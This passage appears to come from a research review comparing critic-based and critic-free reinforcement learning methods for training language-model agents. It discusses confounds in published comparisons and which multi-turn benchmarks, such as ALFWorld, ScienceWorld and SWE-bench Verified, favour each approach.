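Every row in the table comes from researchers who were proposing a critic-based method and had more reason to improve it than its competitors. Li and colleagues tried to repair GRPO when it crashed on WebShop with a model that reasons at length. They removed the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting from the initial model, and they used more tasks with fewer episodes each. Only the last change helped, and it delayed the crash without preventing it. But they also tuned PPO's learning rates, batch settings, discount and $\lambda$. They conclude that GRPO has a fundamental limitation in multi-turn tasks, yet Hu and colleagues trained agents stably while assigning credit uniformly within each episode, as GRPO does.

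That critic-free ALFWorld result also makes VETTA's lead less convincing. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and *FlashREINFORCE* scored 98.3% in familiar rooms, where VETTA scored 95.5%. The studies used different training set-ups, so these scores don't prove that the critic-free method is better, but they do show that training without a critic can achieve far more than GRPO's 77.6%. Hu and colleagues compared their method only with other critic-free methods.

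Differences in the number of episodes per task make the critic's effect harder to isolate. SAO trained on 128 problems in each batch and GRPO on 16, so some of SAO's lead could come from a greater variety of problems. The controlled *FlashREINFORCE* test suggests that variety alone may not matter much, but it compared 128 problems with 32 rather than 16 and used a small model. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparisons of PPO and GRPO by using eight episodes per task for both methods.

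None of the comparisons in the table holds total computation equal across methods. Going by the VETTA timing tests on ALFWorld, a method without a full-size critic could make about a third more updates in the same training time. Matching training time would make little difference in a comparison with the two-block critic. Group methods may lose time waiting for slow episodes, which a count of arithmetic operations wouldn't include. A fair test would therefore need to report both total computation and elapsed time.

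Most of the models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and even the 30-billion-parameter ones use only about 3 billion for each token. In Zhang's audit of a fixed set of papers, only 9 of the 27 on agents, mixed settings or multiple agents reported repeated training runs. Zhang declined to rank methods across papers because their models, data, budgets and task versions differ too much.

### Tasks that favour each side

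Long tasks with late rewards provide the best evidence for critics. Ren and colleagues tested methods with and without critics on Automation Bench, where training episodes could last 50 turns. Across both model sizes, the critic-based methods scored between 11.5% and 15.0%, while GRPO and GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio for the complete response, scored between 4.3% and 6.2%. This gap is much larger than the differences among the critic-based methods. On ScienceWorld, which also allowed up to 50 turns, Turn-PPO beat GiGPO by more than 10 points on 1,819 test tasks. Token-level PPO beat GiGPO by only 0.4 points, so how the critic assigned credit mattered more than having a critic.

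Critics also do well when the environment gives useful rewards during an episode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GRPO failed in their visual tasks because it could not use such rewards at each turn. Even without the three robot-arm tasks on which GRPO scored zero, its average was 54%, compared with 73% for token-level PPO. On the two indoor navigation tests, however, GRPO was within 3 points of PPO.

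Critic-free methods are competitive when tasks are short or when the agent often returns to the same states. On WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded 75.2% of the time and VETTA 76.0%, a difference too small to favour either. On HLE, GRPO did better than PPO at 4 billion parameters, and the two were nearly equal at 30 billion (8.33% and 8.31%). Answers to HLE's expert-level questions may depend more on what the model knows and how it reasons than on identifying one bad search.

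The results for software repair are less clear. A critic should have an advantage there, because repairs can take hundreds of turns and their states rarely repeat. But SAO leads GRPO by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is about one standard error of the difference between two independent scores on 500 tasks.
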